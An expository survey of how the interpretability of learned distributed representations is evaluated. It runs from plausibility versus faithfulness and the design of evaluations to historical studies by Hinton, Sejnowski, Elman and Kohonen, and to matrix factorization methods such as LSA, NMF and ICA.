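# How the interpretability of learned distributed representations is evaluated

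## What is judged when a representation is called interpretable

A neural network converts each input, such as a word, a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers called a representation, and does the rest of its work on that list. The representation is a by-product of training, which adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) between simple computing elements (units or neurons) until the network does its task well. Statistical methods that compress a large collection of texts into a few hundred columns of numbers also produce representations.

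Research on the interpretability of representations studies whether people can read them, meaning that a given number or column stands for something a person could name. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms a person can understand. Because this definition depends on a person's understanding, interpretability is harder to measure than accuracy. Evaluating it means finding out how far people can read a representation, using a procedure that other researchers can repeat and that could show the representation to be hard to read.

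### Patterns over many units

The easiest network to interpret would have one unit for each concept, such as a cat unit that is active when there is a cat and silent otherwise. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations* (1986). In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

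Their chapter describes a network that maps written words to meanings. A middle layer sits between the units for letters and the units for elements of meaning, and each unit in it responds to a set of words. In a made-up example, one unit responds to *cab, can, cap, car* and *cat*, and another to *bat, cat, hat, mat* and *rat*. If both are active, the word is *cat*. Neither unit represents *cat* by itself, so this layer identifies the word only by the overlap between the two sets.

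It may seem that such vague units must make the network sloppy. They need not. Each middle unit supports every element of meaning that belongs to any of its words, so the first unit supports taxis and tins along with whiskers. An element of meaning switches on only if every active middle unit supports it. The elements of *cat* always pass this test, and a wrong element passes only by accident. If a proportion *p* of all words have that element in their meaning, each set holds *w* words and *u* middle units are active, the probability of the accident is

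[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1)]^*u*.

With five active units and five words per set, an element of meaning found in one word in a hundred is wrongly included about once in ten million cases. For an element found in one word in ten, the error rate is about half a percent. The network can therefore recover the right meaning almost perfectly from units that have no clear meaning individually.

In a small simulation of distributed coding with 20 words and 20 middle units, removing any one of those units typically caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas a network with one unit per word would have lost a word 

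outright. Distributed coding also generalises automatically. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, a weight change that records a chimpanzee's liking for onions also changes what the network predicts about gorillas. Hinton and colleagues concede that local coding has one advantage, that the theorist can more easily know what the individual parts stand for. Most of the difficulty in evaluating interpretability arises because this is harder with distributed coding.

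"Component" here means any single part of a representation that is being judged. It may be a unit, an axis of a vector space, a topic (a weighted list of words that a statistical model extracts from documents), or a direction that a second model has learned, such as a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activity as a few active features).

### Why a useful representation can be unreadable

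The activity of *m* units gives the coordinates of a point in *m*-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. Networks tend to place similar items close together, and much of a representation's usefulness comes from the distances between items. Whether the individual axes can be interpreted is a separate question.

A rotation turns the axes while keeping every distance between points. In symbols, it multiplies each vector *x* by a matrix *R* with *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, so that the inner product of two vectors, from which lengths, angles and distances all follow, stays the same:

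(*Rx*)ᵀ(*Ry*) = *x*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*Ry* = *x*ᵀ*y*.

Rotating all the word vectors together leaves each word's nearest neighbours unchanged. A later layer that takes a weighted sum of the coordinates will also give the same output, provided that its weights are rotated in the same way. But each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, possibly all of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two neurons each represent one feature. Rotating this code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. No information is lost, since rotating the code back restores the original.

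Training often does not favor one set of axes over another. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that, in a model built on embeddings (vectors that stand for items such as words or products), rotating the embedding coordinates leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the coordinates are not unique. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) calls axes like these non-identifiable and interchangeable.

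Good performance on a task is no evidence that anyone can read a representation's components. Researchers can, however, look for a rotation that makes the components easier to read. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, start from word vectors on axes ordered by variance, rescale them so that all axes have equal variance, and then rotate them to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. On one of the resulting axes, the words with high values include *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*. The rotation changes no inner product, so a test based on word similarity cannot distinguish the vectors before and after it, although a person reading the axes can.

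Some networks can't be rotated this freely. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and a rotation just before that step generally changes the result. When the architecture or training singles out a set of axes in some such way, researchers call those axes a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that features spread over many neurons are expected without a privileged basis, but are more surprising when each neuron has a separate nonlinearity, because features that share a neuron may interfere with each other. So whether it makes sense to judge single units at all depends on the layer.

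### Polysemantic components

A component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle visual property, the researchers generated images that excite the neuron strongly. They found eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common feature. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them applies to all 25 pairs of meanings.

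The 45-degree case shows that rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, and there an evaluator only has to find the right axes. Neurons can also be polysemantic because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Five directions in a plane, for example, cannot all be at right angles to one another, so no rotation can give each its own axis. An evaluator who finds that most neurons in a layer are polysemantic cannot yet tell whether the layer has clean features in other directions.

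Judgments of polysemanticity depend partly on the judge, because definitions of the term, including the one in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), use the word "unrelated". A reader who thinks about meanings sees a jumble in the set *cab, can, cap, car, cat*, while one who looks at spelling sees that every word starts with "ca".

### Making sense and being true

Suppose a researcher prints the ten words with the highest values on some axis, and all ten are about cooking. The list makes sense, and the axis may carry information about cooking. But it might also respond, at lower values, to chemistry and gardening, in which case "instructions with quantities" would be a better description. Or the axis might track cooking accurately, but nothing later in the network uses it.

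Evaluations of interpretability often treat two questions as one: whether the evidence about a component makes sense to a person, and whether that person's interpretation correctly describes what the component does in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same distinction for explanations of a model's decisions. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. They worry that a judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no account.

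An explanation can help people even if it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

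Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Asking people whether "cooking" seems a good label for an axis does measure only plausibility, but the rule is too strict for components. A person can propose the label, use it to predict which new inputs will activate the component, and check those predictions against the component's activity. Olah and colleagues did roughly this for neurons that seemed to detect curves. They drew artificial curves of varying orientation and curvature and checked that the neurons fired only near the expected angle. They also examined how later units used the neurons, and built a replacement with hand-set weights that largely mimicked the originals.

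Faithfulness to the model also comes in degrees. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder can recover information about the feature from the activity. At higher levels, researchers have identified the feature's own direction, or have shown that intervening on it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, an account in terms of features predicts what the network will do in situations not used to build the account. Shi and colleagues note that the network need not use a feature that people can describe well in words. Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the choice among these proxies as an open problem, because the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and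 models.

### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluations of components all have the same few parts, and readers can look for each part to understand what a published score means.

Researchers first choose which components to judge. Their results can support a claim about the whole representation if they sample axes at random, but not if they pick a few attractive ones. They then show evidence about each component to a judge, who may be a person or a program. The evidence is usually the ten highest-scoring words on an axis, which don't show how the axis behaves on ordinary words. The judge uses the evidence to perform a task, such as naming the theme, rating how well the words go together, or predicting whether a new word will score high. The researchers turn the answers into a score, such as the share of correct answers or a correlation.

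The remaining part, the control, is the easiest to leave out. It is a comparison case that shows what score is possible without real structure. A resourceful judge can find a theme in almost any ten words, so if people name a theme for 70 percent of the axes, the figure means little until the same people have tried ten words drawn at random. Other controls use a random network or give the judge a description of a different component. A high reference point is useful too, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task.

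The score can then be judged on its reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies these ideas to tests of AI models, counts stability across rewordings and random seeds as part of reliability. The average length of an axis's top ten words, for example, is perfectly reliable because every calculation gives the same number, but it has no validity as a measure of interpretability.

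For learned components, "repeated" can mean that different judges agree about the same axis, or that a second training run from another random start yields the same axes. Even when the judges agree, the second run may yield different axes, which is quite possible in a model for which rotating the axes makes no difference. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the instability of features across random seeds among the challenges and failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

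Validity takes more work to establish. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the kinds of evidence that measurement science accepts, which apply easily to interpretability scores. The test should cover the whole claim, not only the part that is easy to measure. A test on top words alone, for example, covers little of a claim about all inputs. The score should agree with an outside criterion, such as how well people can predict the component. It should also rise and fall with related measures, but not with unrelated ones, such as how common the words are.

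### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim found that much evaluation of interpretability rested on "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this, because the methods looked reasonable to people, who are the right test subjects. But it gave no way to compare methods, so they proposed classifying evaluations by who takes part and what the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it and researchers count the errors. This directly tests how well the system serves its purpose, but it takes a great deal of expert time. Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or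 say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead, a program computes a formal property, such as sparsity (having few nonzero values), as a proxy for interpretability.

The third kind of evaluation is practical to run on thousands of components, but its validity depends entirely on the other two. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. For example, sparsity counts as evidence of interpretability only if someone has shown that people understand sparse models better.

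The division does not rank evaluations by how well they test whether an explanation is true to the model. Explanations that are merely plausible can still do well on a real task with real experts, as with the random highlights. Among the simplified tasks, choosing the better of two explanations tests whether they make sense to people, while predicting the model's output can at least reveal that an explanation is wrong. The term for proxy evaluations, "functionally-grounded", has also shifted in meaning. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey that applies the scheme to language processing, describes functionally-grounded evaluation as checking how well an explanation reflects the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own example, sparsity, does not check this, so a paper that reports "functionally-grounded" results may have tested either whether explanations make sense or whether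 they reflect the model.

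## Reading weights, clusters and maps by eye (1986 to the 1990s)

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a way to train networks with hidden units, which sit between the input and the output and whose activity the task does not specify. The procedure, back-propagation, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. The hidden units learn to represent something useful, but nobody chooses what. To find out what the units represented, researchers drew pictures of their weights or activity and described what they saw.

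### The weights of single units

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian. Each has twelve people in the same arrangement, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees yield 104 facts involving twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew. The network receives a person and a relationship and must activate the output unit of everyone who fits. For example, given Colin and "has aunt", it should activate two units, because Colin has two aunts.

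The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship, so it contains no information about which people are alike. The person units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 output units. With only six hidden units for 24 people, the network can't keep a separate unit for each person.

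Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and held back four for testing. He then drew the 144 weights from the people to their six hidden units as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with the area showing the size of the weight. For each unit, he put the English people's weights in the top row and their Italian counterparts' weights directly beneath, so matching rows meant that the unit did not encode nationality.

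Unit 1 mainly distinguished English people from Italians, while most of the other units did not encode this difference. Unit 2 coded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 coded the branch of the family. The input contains no explicit information about generations or branches, but both help with the task. For instance, a husband belongs to the same generation as his wife, so a network that codes generation can rule out most wrong answers to "has husband" for every couple at once.

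Hinton also adjusted the training to make the weights easier to read. After each update he shrank every weight by 0.2 percent, so a weight stayed large only if the error kept pushing it back up. In the long run the two effects balance, and the size of a weight then indicates how useful it is for reducing the error. This has a side effect, because shrinking the weights amounts to penalising the sum of their squares. Two units that each have a weight of *w*/2 cost less than one unit with a weight of *w*:

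(*w*/2)² + (*w*/2)² = *w*²/2 < *w*².

Two units therefore sometimes develop nearly the same weights, each half as large as a single unit would need. A step Hinton took to make the network readable could also change the weights its units learned.

Hinton was at first surprised that none of the six units coded a person's sex. He explains that each relationship term already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female), so the sex of the first person adds no information. One of the relationship units coded only the sex of the answer. He adds that a term like "spouse" would have created more pressure to code the first person's sex. Retraining the network with such a term would test this prediction.

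The four held-back facts provide some evidence beyond the picture. Hinton ran the whole procedure twice from different random weights, counting an answer as right if the correct output unit rose above 0.5 and all the others stayed below it. One network got all four facts right and the other got three. In every test case he displays, the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family. We would expect this if most hidden units ignore nationality, so it supports his reading of the weights.

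Four test cases are very few, though. Hinton also reports test scores for both runs but shows only one picture of the person weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second network would again have a generation unit.

### Clusters of averaged patterns

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) answered this question for a larger network, NETtalk, which converts English spelling to sound. The version they analysed takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. It has 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights, and it got 95 percent of sounds right on a dictionary of 1,000 common words.

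Sejnowski and Rosenberg first examined single hidden units. A few had clear roles, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given letter. Because they could learn so little from individual units, Sejnowski and Rosenberg then studied patterns of activity across the units.

They first listed every pairing of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as in *cat*. For each pairing they averaged the activity of every hidden unit over all the places where it occurs in the training words. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector in a cluster of its own, merges the two closest clusters, and repeats this until only one is left. In the version they used, the distance between clusters *A* and *B* is the distance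 between their two most dissimilar members:

*d*(*A*, *B*) = max ‖*a* − *b*‖, taken over all *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*.

The sequence of merges forms a tree, in which similar vectors join near the tips and dissimilar groups join near the root.

NETtalk's tree had all the vowels on one side and all the consonants on the other. Among the vowels, letter-sound pairings that shared a letter tended to group together, whereas the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchies apart from some details. They could not find units in different networks that had the same function, and they concluded that researchers should look for a network's stable properties in groups of units rather than single units.

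This is good evidence of reliability, but only for the patterns. Clustering uses only the distances between patterns, so two networks with the same representation on rotated axes would produce identical trees, even if only one had readable units.

The split between vowels and consonants at the top of the tree may also partly reflect the output code that Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose. That code describes consonants mainly by features such as "stop" and "nasal" and vowels mainly by height and tension. A hidden layer that has to produce two such different kinds of output will probably separate them.

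*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) uses a task whose output provides no such help. The network reads a stream of words and predicts the next one. It has 150 hidden units, and another 150 context units hold a copy of the hidden pattern from the previous step, so its response to a word depends on the words before it. The vocabulary has 29 nouns and verbs. Each word is a string of 31 bits with a single bit turned on, so the code gives no information about which words are similar.

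A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food noun. Elman joined them into one stream of about 27,500 words, with no breaks between sentences, and trained the network on six passes through it. He then froze the weights, ran the stream through again, and saved the hidden pattern at every word. He averaged the patterns for each distinct word, such as *boy* or *cookie*, and clustered the resulting 29 vectors.

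The tree separated nouns from verbs. The verbs split according to whether they require a direct object, can take one, or never take one. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into human and nonhuman, and the nonhuman ones into large and small animals. The inanimate nouns included groups of breakable things and edible things.

Elman also tried a new word, *zog*, using a bit that had never been on during training. He generated new sentences in which *zog* replaced *man*, ran them through the frozen network, and clustered again. *Zog* appeared in the tree where *man* had been. This test is more like a prediction than a description, because anyone who trusts the tree can say beforehand where the new word should go.

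### Groups that come from averaging or from the text

A footnote in Elman's paper reports an objection from Tony Plate. The hidden pattern at each word depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words. Averaging each word's hidden patterns over all its contexts could therefore give *boy* and *girl* similar vectors even in a network that had learned nothing.

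The objection also applies to the *zog* test. Training had never changed the weights from *zog*'s input bit, so its resemblance to *man* could only come from the words that preceded it. The result shows that the network carries information about context, but not that training was necessary for *zog* to resemble *man*.

Plate proposed clustering the individual occurrences instead of the averages. Elman did this for all 27,000 or so patterns. No occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch, and the upper part of the tree was the same as before. The grouping therefore doesn't depend on averaging, but some of it may not require learning. Even in an untrained network, each word's input bit adds its own fixed amount to the hidden units' input. This might be enough to keep the word's occurrences together, and shared contexts might still make the patterns for different nouns similar. Clustering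 the patterns of an untrained network on the same sentences would show how much of the tree needs training.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment and got a worse tree, which separated nouns from verbs poorly and mixed up some of the smaller classes. Their network also had a higher prediction error, 0.2 against Elman's 0.05. They suggest that this may be because they gave each word its own input unit, but that explanation is doubtful because Elman also gave each word its own bit.

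They then tried averaging the hidden patterns by the word to be predicted instead of the word just read, because a hidden pattern has to support a prediction. The resulting tree was much better. It separated nouns from verbs and clearly distinguished the kinds of noun. Clustering the change that each word caused in the hidden pattern worked about as well. There was a sensible reason to try both alternatives, but a researcher who can choose among three averages after seeing the trees has three chances to find a good one.

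For their most important comparison, Chater and Conkey calculated from the text alone how likely each word was to be followed by every other word, then clustered the words by these probabilities. The resulting tree closely resembled the one from their network's hidden patterns and had the same faults. They found that the other two averages also had counterparts in the text statistics, and concluded that the hidden patterns reflect the statistics of the sequences quite directly.

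Elman's network is still interesting, since it had to pick up those statistics to predict well. But if simple word counts yield the same groups, the tree is evidence only that the network tracks the counts. It would take other evidence to show that the network has word classes in a stronger sense, such as a part of its activity that it uses for "noun" wherever a noun occurs.

### Self-organizing maps

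Teuvo Kohonen developed the self-organizing map in the early 1980s as a network whose units were laid out on a sheet so that a person could view them directly. Honkela's *Description of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Map* explains the method with a map of colours. Each colour is a vector of three numbers for its red, green and blue content. Brown, for example, is (165, 42, 42). The map is a grid of 7 by 11 nodes, and each node *i* has a model vector *m*ᵢ of three numbers, which can be random at the start.

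Training takes one colour *x* at a time and compares it with every model vector. The node with the closest one is the best-matching node, *c*. The algorithm then moves the model vectors of *c* and of the nodes near it on the grid some of the way towards *x*:

*m*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *m*ᵢ(*t*) + α(*t*)[*x*(*t*) − *m*ᵢ(*t*)] for every node *i* in the neighbourhood of *c*.

All other nodes stay the same. If α is 0.2 and a node in the neighbourhood has the model vector (100, 100, 100), an input of brown changes it to (113, 88.4, 88.4). Neighbours on the grid end up with similar model vectors because they move towards the same inputs. The neighbourhood starts wide, which arranges the map as a whole. Both the neighbourhood and α shrink during training so that later changes are more local.

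Training does not use the colours' names. Afterwards, the researcher finds the best-matching node for each colour and labels that node with the colour's name. If the map has worked, the names of similar colours are close together.

To map words in the same way, researchers need a vector for each word that reflects how it is used. Ritter and Kohonen published two such maps in 1989. One was a map of animals, built from each animal's name and a set of attribute values. The other used short artificial sentences, and each word's context was the sequence in which it appeared. According to Newman and Polk, this map arranged words by their logical roles, such as subject noun, object noun and verb. The sentence map is more informative because it started from word order alone. In the animal map, people had already described the animals in terms that other people understand, so animals that shared many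 attributes were bound to be close in the input.

Later maps used natural text. *Learning to Understand* describes one that Honkela, Pulkki and Kohonen made in 1995 from an English translation of the Grimm fairy tales. The map contained the 150 most common words, and the verbs formed a separate area at the top. Kohonen (2010) mapped Chinese words and reported that their positions seemed to reflect their roles in the sentence as well as their word classes. In these reports, the evidence for meaning is still that somebody recognised an area on the map.

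Maps do come with numerical measures of quality, and one might hope that these would replace the eye. Honkela defines the average quantization error as the average distance between an input and the model vector of its best-matching node:

E{‖*x* − *m*_*c*(*x*)‖}.

A low error means that the model vectors are close to the data, but the formula doesn't include the labels or the positions of the nodes. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the map is a row of four nodes. The error is zero if the nodes hold 1, 2, 3, 4 in order, and it is still zero if they hold 3, 1, 4, 2, although neighbours no longer resemble each other. Similarly, the verbs of the Grimm map could be scattered over the whole grid, by moving each node together with its model vector, without changing the error.

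Adding nodes can also reduce the error without making the map more meaningful. With a node for every word, the error can fall to zero even if the word vectors are random numbers. A measure that compared neighbouring nodes would detect the scrambling, but because it would use only the vectors, it couldn't show whether a person would recognise what the words in an area have in common. If the vectors describe each word's average position on the page, for example, a perfectly ordered map will group words by page position, which no reader cares about.

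### The case for and against inspection

The early studies showed that networks that started from random weights, with inputs that carried no information about similarity, developed internal patterns that matched distinctions people already make. This was not obvious beforehand. Inspection also revealed things the researchers hadn't expected, such as the absence of a unit for sex, and it could produce disappointing results, as it did for most of NETtalk's units and for Chater and Conkey's first tree. It also suggested tests, since without looking at the weights, nobody would have had a reason to interpret the faint activation of the wrong family in Hinton's outputs.

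Hierarchical clustering returns a tree for any data, even 29 vectors of random numbers, because it keeps merging the two closest clusters until only one remains. The hierarchical look of Elman's tree is therefore no evidence that the network's patterns are organised hierarchically.

Agreement with a division fixed in advance is much better evidence. There are about 268 million ways to divide 29 words into two groups, so a tree made from noise would hardly ever put all the nouns on one side and all the verbs on the other. Elman's word classes were fixed in advance, as part of the program that generated his sentences, so his result can't plausibly be noise. The serious alternatives, raised by Plate and by Chater and Conkey, are that the structure is real but comes from the text or the averaging.

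The finer labels are less secure, because researchers can choose them after seeing which words cluster together. Elman calls one branch "large animals", but in the program that generated his sentences, *dragon* and *monster* belong to a class of aggressive nouns, which are the subjects of verbs such as *smash* and *eat*. The network never received any information about size. "Large", "aggressive" and "things that smash" all fit the branch, and a reader can't choose between them from the tree alone. Another branch is labelled "nouns which appeared as subjects of agentless active verbs", which few people would have proposed before looking, and such flexible labelling makes it hard to say which branch would have counted as a failure.

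Researchers also choose which examples to publish. Hinton assigns specific roles to three of the six person units and says little about the other three except that they don't distinguish between nationalities. His summary of the network may be fair, but readers can't learn from it how many units are interpretable, because he gives no criterion for judging a unit uninterpretable.

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) shows both why selecting examples is attractive and how to make it easier to defend. Elman had come to think that clustering shows the hidden patterns only indirectly and neglects how they change as a sentence unfolds. He trained a new network on sentences with relative clauses, rotated its 70 hidden axes so that the first few captured the most variation, and plotted the network's path along some of the new axes word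 by word.

After looking at the paths, he identified the second axis as marking whether the main subject was singular or plural. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had been in the training data. The two paths stayed apart through the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the network no longer needs the subject's number. This timing makes the interpretation more convincing than a label on a static group would be. To show how the network represented clauses inside clauses, he plotted axes 1 and 11, one of 2,415 possible pairs. He reported that all sentences with the same grammatical form gave the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the pattern in this pair appeared by chance.

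Even a correct reading may describe information the network doesn't need for its task. Elman notes that his network gave successive relative clauses different patterns, although it could have predicted the next word without distinguishing them. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) had clustered the hidden patterns of a similar network and found information about its whole path through a sequence. According to Elman, they later found that such a network kept track of its path even where the task made no use of it.

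In all of these studies, the people who labelled the diagrams also knew how the training data had been made. A second reader who saw Elman's cluster tree of 29 words but not his sentence templates might have agreed with the noun and verb labels but not with the label for large animals.

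## From reading components to matching them with word classes (1990 to 2010)

Matrix factorization produces separate components that can be interpreted one at a time, whereas a cluster tree shows only which words have similar patterns. It starts from a large table of counts, such as how often each word occurs in each document, and approximates the table as a product of smaller ones. Each word then has a value on each of perhaps a hundred components. Researchers usually interpret a component by sorting the words by their values on it and looking at the top of the list.

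Many factorizations fit the same table equally well, so the words that rank highest on each component depend on the extra conditions that a method places on its components.

### Singular value decomposition

Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, wanted a search system that could find a relevant document even if it shared no words with the query. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a table *X* of words by documents as

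*X* = *T S D*′.

*T* has a row for each word and *D* has a row for each document. *S* contains only a list of positive numbers, one per component, in decreasing order. The columns of *T* are at right angles to one another, as are those of *D*. Keeping only the first *k* components gives the closest approximation to *X*, in squared error, that is possible with *k* components.

Their worked example uses nine titles of technical memoranda, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory, and the twelve words that occur in more than one title. They picked the titles so that two components would be enough. The query "human computer interaction" is then close to all five titles on that subject, including two that share no words with it.

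Sorting the twelve words by their weights in *T* gives two readable lists. The first component has *system* (0.64), *user* (0.40) and *EPS* (0.30) at the top, and the second has *graph* (0.62), *trees* (0.49) and *minors* (0.45). If we scale the word vectors for comparing words, as Deerwester and colleagues do, and then rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, the rotation doesn't change any similarity between words, but the strongest words on one of the new axes are *graph*, *system*, *user*, *survey* and *trees*, a mixture of both subjects.

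Deerwester and colleagues never claimed that the components of SVD were easy to understand, though later critics often complain that they are not. They write that they make "no attempt to interpret the underlying factors", and they did not rotate them towards a meaningful orientation. They needed only a representation that would retrieve documents well, so they chose the number of components, usually 50 to 100, by retrieval performance. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, also judged the method by its performance, reporting that it acquired English vocabulary at a rate comparable to schoolchildren.

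### Non-negative matrix factorization

SVD components are hard to read partly because they have both positive and negative weights. A word's count of 3 in some document might be the sum of 10 from one component and −7 from another, in which case neither component describes the document by itself. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, removed this cancellation by approximating a table *V* as *WH*, where every entry of *W* and *H* is zero or more. This constraint also rules out most rotations. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the second pair is not allowed because it contains a negative number.

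The algorithm starts from non-negative numbers and repeatedly multiplies each of them by a correction. For the amount of component *a* in document *μ*, the step is

*H*ₐμ ← *H*ₐμ Σᵢ *W*ᵢₐ *V*ᵢμ / (*WH*)ᵢμ,

where *i* runs over the words. The ratio compares each real count with the current approximation. If the approximation is too low for the words that matter to component *a*, the correction exceeds 1 and the entry grows. If the fit is exact, every ratio is 1, and because each column of *W* sums to one, so is the correction. A similar step updates *W*. Multiplying by a correction that is never negative cannot make an entry negative.

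Lee and Seung first applied the method to 2,429 small photographs of faces, using 49 components. The components from principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD, looked like ghostly whole faces, some of them distorted. The non-negative components looked like parts of faces, such as mouths and noses. Lee and Seung then factorized the word counts of encyclopedia articles into 200 components and listed the strongest words in some of them. One component included *supreme* and *court*, and another *president* and *congress*. The article on the Constitution of the United States used both components. The word *lead* was strong in one component with *metal*, *copper* and *steel*, and in another with *person*, *rules* and *law*.

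These lists are easy to read, and the two uses of *lead* are a particularly good sign, because the algorithm had no information that the word has two meanings. But Lee and Seung had 200 components to choose from, and we can't tell from their examples how many of the others would have looked as good. They also warned that the method might not find parts in pictures of objects seen from very different viewpoints, or of objects with many moving joints.

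### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), which Yamagiwa and colleagues used on their word vectors, allows negative numbers and looks for the best rotation. Its standard illustration is a cocktail party, where several microphones record different mixtures of the same voices and the task is to recover each voice. The model is

*x* = *As*,

where *x* holds the recordings, *s* the unknown voices and *A* the unknown proportions in which they mix. For words, a "recording" is how often words occur in a certain context, and a "voice" is a hidden property, such as being a plural noun.

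SVD or principal component analysis first reduces the number of dimensions and, after rescaling, gives uncorrelated components with a variance of one. Any rotation preserves these properties, so they can't be used to choose among rotations. ICA chooses the rotation that makes the components most nearly independent, so that a word's value on one component gives as little information as possible about its value on another. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to have a more bell-shaped distribution than the quantities themselves, so the algorithm looks for axes on which the distribution is least like a bell curve.

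One measure of this is kurtosis, which for values centred on zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. Take four points at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). On either axis the variance is 4.5 and the kurtosis is 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes every coordinate about 2.12 or −2.12, which leaves the variance at 4.5 but lowers the kurtosis to 1. An algorithm that maximises kurtosis would select the original axes, on which each point has only one nonzero value.

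This preference suits word counts, where most values are zero or small and a few are large. But ICA also assumes that the components of the data are independent, and Lee and Seung thought this a bad assumption for finding parts, since parts such as eyes and noses tend to occur together. When they discuss applying ICA to the faces, they describe the resulting pictures as whole faces again. So by 1999 researchers had proposed rival conditions for producing readable components, and the evidence for each was largely that its examples looked good.

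### WordICA by hand

In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) also began with examples. They took 4.9 million words of e-mail from Connectionists, a mailing list for neural network researchers, and chose 100 words to analyse. For each one, they counted how often 2,000 common words came directly after it. They added one to every count and took the logarithm so that very frequent words would dominate less. They then used ICA to reduce the data to ten features.

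They read the results in two ways. They drew a bar chart of the ten feature values for individual words, and they listed the strongest words for every feature. Half of those lists begin as follows:

| Feature | Strongest words |
|---|---|
| 2 | is, are, have, has, i, we, they |
| 4 | science, university, engineering, research, psychology, neuroscience, technology |
| 7 | the, an, and, or, their, its, are |
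| 9 | their, our, your, my, learning, research, processing |
| 10 | will, can, may, should, would, must, did |

Feature 10 consists almost entirely of modal verbs, such as *can* and *must*. The bar charts also showed words combining features sensibly. Singular nouns such as *model* were strong on feature 3, and their plurals were strong on both 3 and 5. *Psychology* and *neuroscience* had feature 3 and feature 4, which seems to stand for sciences.

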